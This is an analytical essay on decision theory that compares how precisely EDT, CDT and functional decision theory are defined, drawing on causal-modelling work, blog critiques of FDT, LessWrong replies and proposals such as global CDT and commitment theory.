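In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, the statistician Sjölander (2026) argues that decision theorists in general leave a lot undefined. He complains that they often claim one theory outperforms another without saying what it means for a theory to perform well. He also thinks they rarely distinguish an agent's beliefs about the world from the facts.

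His own definitions start with a list of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives the variable's value as a function of its causes and a random term that stands for everything else. An agent is one complete set of values for the random terms. He then adds two variables, D for the decision theory she follows and M for her own model of the world. An agent follows EDT or CDT if her act, A, comes from the corresponding rule:

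EDT: A = the act a that maximises E(U | A = a; M)

CDT: A = the act a that maximises E(U(a); M)

U is her utility, and U(a) is the utility she would get if something outside the model set her act to a. The M shows that these averages come from her model, which may be mistaken.

Nobody has done this for FDT, but even defining CDT involves a choice. The averages above are for a whole population. Suppose that smoking is better for 60% of people and worse for the rest, and that everyone gets a utility of 1 for the option that suits her and 0 for the other. Under CDT in Sjölander's sense, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.6. If each person instead knows her own U(a) and maximises it, the average is 1. He calls this personal decision theory. I expect most philosophers would reply that CDT was always about the agent's own case, but he says he found no clear statement of this in the literature.

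When the model includes the agent's theory, the act of someone who follows CDT or EDT depends only on her theory and her model of the world. A lesion that affects neither can't affect whether she smokes, so it can only matter for people who follow some other rule. Levinstein and Soares had to add details to Murder Lesion for much the same reason. Anyone who models the agent's reasoning explicitly has to say how the lesion affects it, so Sjölander's version suggests that the need for such details isn't a weakness specific to FDT.

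To compare theories, he imagines a policy-maker who can get everyone to follow a single theory and wants the highest average utility. He proves that, by this measure, CDT does at least as well as EDT, and personal decision theory does at least as well as any other theory. Both results assume that the agents' models are correct in the relevant respects and that a theory affects people's utility only through their acts.

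Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. If the predictor is accurate enough, followers of EDT take one box and followers of CDT take both. The second box gains CDT's followers $1,000, but the predictor's response to their theory costs them $1,000,000 × Δ on average, so CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001. The same threshold applies to w, the share of predictions that come from Fiona's function. Unlike w, Δ is an ordinary causal effect, which a randomised trial could measure.

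Sjölander's definitions are exact, but the ranking depends on an arrow from the agent's theory to the prediction, which he includes because he believes it fits the usual story. He doesn't expect everyone to accept his framework, and a causal theorist could object that a policy-maker and an agent ask different questions. CDT and EDT are therefore less tidy than their defenders sometimes suggest, but each has at least one complete formal statement, while FDT has none.

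### Too vague and also wrong

A June 2026 essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, prompted the LessWrong replies. It repeats the complaints by Schwarz and MacAskill in a stronger form. It argues that there is "literally no situation" in which we can derive the correct answer from FDT, and that FDT's answer in Bomb is crazy.

Taken literally, these claims are incompatible, because a theory that gives no verdicts can't give a crazy one. But elsewhere the essay makes an exception for predictors who run an exact simulation of the agent, which removes much of the conflict. "Tall" is vague, so some adults are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, but a four-foot adult clearly isn't. In the same way, FDT could give no verdict about the shrewd judge of character but a clear one about Bomb, where the predictor simulates the agent.

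A critic can also combine the charges by saying that FDT gives no verdict as it stands, but that every reasonable way of completing it would have the agent burn to death. To support this, she has to examine the completions. In the game-tree version of UDT, the verdict depends on what the simulation sees, so she needs to stipulate that it sees a bomb too. Her argument then works against at least that version. Whichever way she combines the charges, she can't also say that FDT is completely empty.

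Bentham's Bulldog has another example that doesn't fit the exception. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor wakes you only if a simulation of you would cut off its leg thirty years after waking, for no further benefit. The simulation is highly correlated with you and is right 99.9% of the time. Bentham's Bulldog says that under FDT you should cut off your leg, but the same essay argues that FDT has no advice about inexact simulations. If so, it has none here. For FDT to apply, the 
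simulation would have to be exact and the errors would have to come from somewhere else.

The essay is more persuasive against one attempt to fill the gap. This attempt lets Fiona use ordinary conditional probabilities, but only to work out what other algorithms do. The lesion isn't an algorithm, so she can apparently smoke without worrying about it. But suppose an algorithm checks whether she has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her decision to smoke is then evidence about what that algorithm did, so she refrains, as a simple evidential theorist would. Limiting the correlations to algorithms therefore doesn't separate FDT from EDT.

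The essay also claims to find a paradox. You play the prisoner's dilemma against someone who has been psychologically identical to you until now, and she defects. FDT supposedly tells you to defect as well. But if you do, you are running the same algorithm, so you should cooperate. If you cooperate, you are running different algorithms, so you should defect. I don't think this argument works against the published formula. If the other player's choice comes from the same function with the same input, Fiona doesn't hold that choice fixed while she considers her own. She compares both cooperating with both defecting, and cooperates. If the other player would defect whatever the function returned, their choices weren't linked, and Fiona should defect. The difficulty is knowing which situation she is in, which is the old problem of determining what computes what.

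The replies on LessWrong mostly defended FDT's verdicts. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that FDT gives the right answers, but its author leaves the objection about logical counterfactuals to people who know that research better. One commenter answered the objection with a worked example. Fiona and her twin sit in a red room and a blue room. They run the same program, except that one is written in a language that swaps capital and small letters. If the program treats the colours alike, Fiona can prove that swapping "red" and "blue" in her reasoning leaves it valid, and that translating between the languages never changes what a program does. So if she cooperates, her twin does too. This links two programs that aren't identical without using statistics, but it relies on proofs, so it has the strengths and limits of proof-based agents.

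Bentham's Bulldog originally wrote that only one academic decision theorist, Levinstein, adopts FDT. According to a correction, Levinstein doesn't adopt it and the number is probably zero. The correction doesn't quote Levinstein or give his reasons, so it is only second-hand evidence of what he thinks now. One LessWrong commenter objects to counting only university philosophers, because some accomplished philosophers now work at AI companies and accept a form of FDT. The number of supporters isn't strong evidence about whether FDT is right, and it matters even less to whether FDT is well defined.

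### Keeping the aim and dropping the machinery

Several people think that FDT's defenders have noticed something important but described it badly. In an exchange MIRI published in 2017, Soares's correspondent suggested that people fail to formalise problems with very good predictors correctly, rather than having the wrong decision theories. Perhaps FDT is a way of turning an ambiguous story into a precise game that game theorists can solve by their usual methods. This fits the game-tree models well. It would also make FDT a method for building models, so any vagueness in it would be a bigger problem than it first seems.

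MacAskill proposes "global CDT". Causal theorists usually evaluate acts by asking which would cause the best results, and he suggests evaluating dispositions, rules and characters in the same way. In Newcomb's problem, the best disposition to have before the predictor arrives is to take one box, but the best act afterwards is still to take both. MacAskill accepts this difference, and global CDT needs only the existing tools of causal decision theory.

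However, global CDT doesn't cover everything FDT was meant to. Like Casper's test, it gives Fiona no reason to cooperate with the alien who reasons as she does. It also gives her two recommendations in Newcomb's problem, which may not satisfy someone who wants a single answer about how many boxes to take.

A proposal from July 2026 replaces FDT with "commitment theory". Everyone agrees that if you could bind yourself in advance not to pay blackmailers who predict you well, you should. You could do the same for other such situations, but you can't foresee them all, so you should commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to. The author calls this the great commitment and says that anyone who makes it will act just like a follower of FDT. Someone who has made it can still think it's irrational to refuse the blackmailer, but she refuses because she committed to, much as she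 might get up early because she told herself to the night before.

This makes FDT's advice seem less strange, but I don't think it makes the advice more definite. The author describes the commitment as tautologically good and leaves the details for later, including what would have happened if you had committed to something else. The author also grants in a footnote that you still need the correct counterfactuals for an agent who is similar but not identical to you. FDT was unclear in these same cases. The author argues that commitment theory does better than global CDT when a predictor uses a deterministic coin, because by the time you learn how it landed, the other result was never really possible. A commitment that covers such cases needs a prior from before you learned the result, as UDT does.

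*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* goes further towards something people could use. It accepts that FDT as stated relies on impossible suppositions and an undefined notion of sameness, but calls these "failures of formulation, not of the underlying idea". Its procedure, which searches for testable matches, does better on the third and fourth of the five standards. It gives the agent a way to find her inputs and explicitly allows for her limits. If the best output would be to look perfectly trustworthy and she can't do that, she should consider only what she can do, such as becoming grateful enough to pay the driver who rescues her.

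It does less well on the second. The author says that agents who are better or worse at finding matches can legitimately decide differently in the same situation, which seems acceptable because people with different evidence should often act differently. But the recommendation about blackmail is unclear even for a single agent. The author writes that she falls back on CDT when others try to extort her by predicting her, but also that a causal theorist typically pays. The procedure also fails against a predictor who rewards her for choosing her second-best option, and, as we saw, falling back on CDT can undo the decision to take one box.

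The author chose CDT as the fallback because people agree more about what it recommends than about what EDT recommends. But a theory with clear advice is also easier to exploit, as Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2021. In their example, an agent may buy at most one of two boxes, which cost $1 each. A seller who predicts her choice with 75% accuracy has put $3 in each box he expects her not to buy. At least one box therefore contains $3, so she must think some box is at least 50% likely to contain it. If she is a causal theorist, she values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. But whichever box she buys has only a 25% chance of containing the money, so she loses 25 cents on average. Many causal theorists would dispute what this proves, but they can all see what the objection is.

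### Whether the metaphysics has to come first

Commitment theory's author also complains that FDT's defenders hide their metaphysics. If somebody switches on an AI and immediately blackmails it, the AI has had no time to make commitments, and refusing will plainly leave it worse off. The author thinks that to make sense of refusing, you need to believe something unusual about reality. You might believe that other versions of you exist who benefit from your refusal, that you are an abstract computation and may not be in this situation at all, or that you can make your own situation never have happened. The author is sympathetic to such views but thinks FDT's defenders should state them openly, because most people don't share them.

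Yudkowsky and Soares treat the scenarios Fiona imagines as aids to calculation and don't claim that they are real. One commenter defends this with a comparison to poker. A good player sometimes rolls dice to decide whether to fold or raise, and if the result is to fold, she folds even when raising would win more. Nobody thinks she must believe in other realities where the roll came out the other way.

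The comparison fails because, when both players are in equilibrium, the options she chooses between at random are equally good for her, so she loses nothing on average by following the dice. But Fiona, with the letter in her hand, loses $1,000,000 by refusing to pay $1,000.

The author is probably right that FDT's defenders owe people a reason to refuse, and a metaphysical view might provide one. But people couldn't use that reason to work out what FDT recommends. Two people could both believe that they are abstract computations and still disagree about whether a predictor who has read one of Fiona's old letters is computing her function. The nearest thing to an exception is a view about which computations a physical system runs. FDT needs such a view, whether or not it counts as metaphysics.
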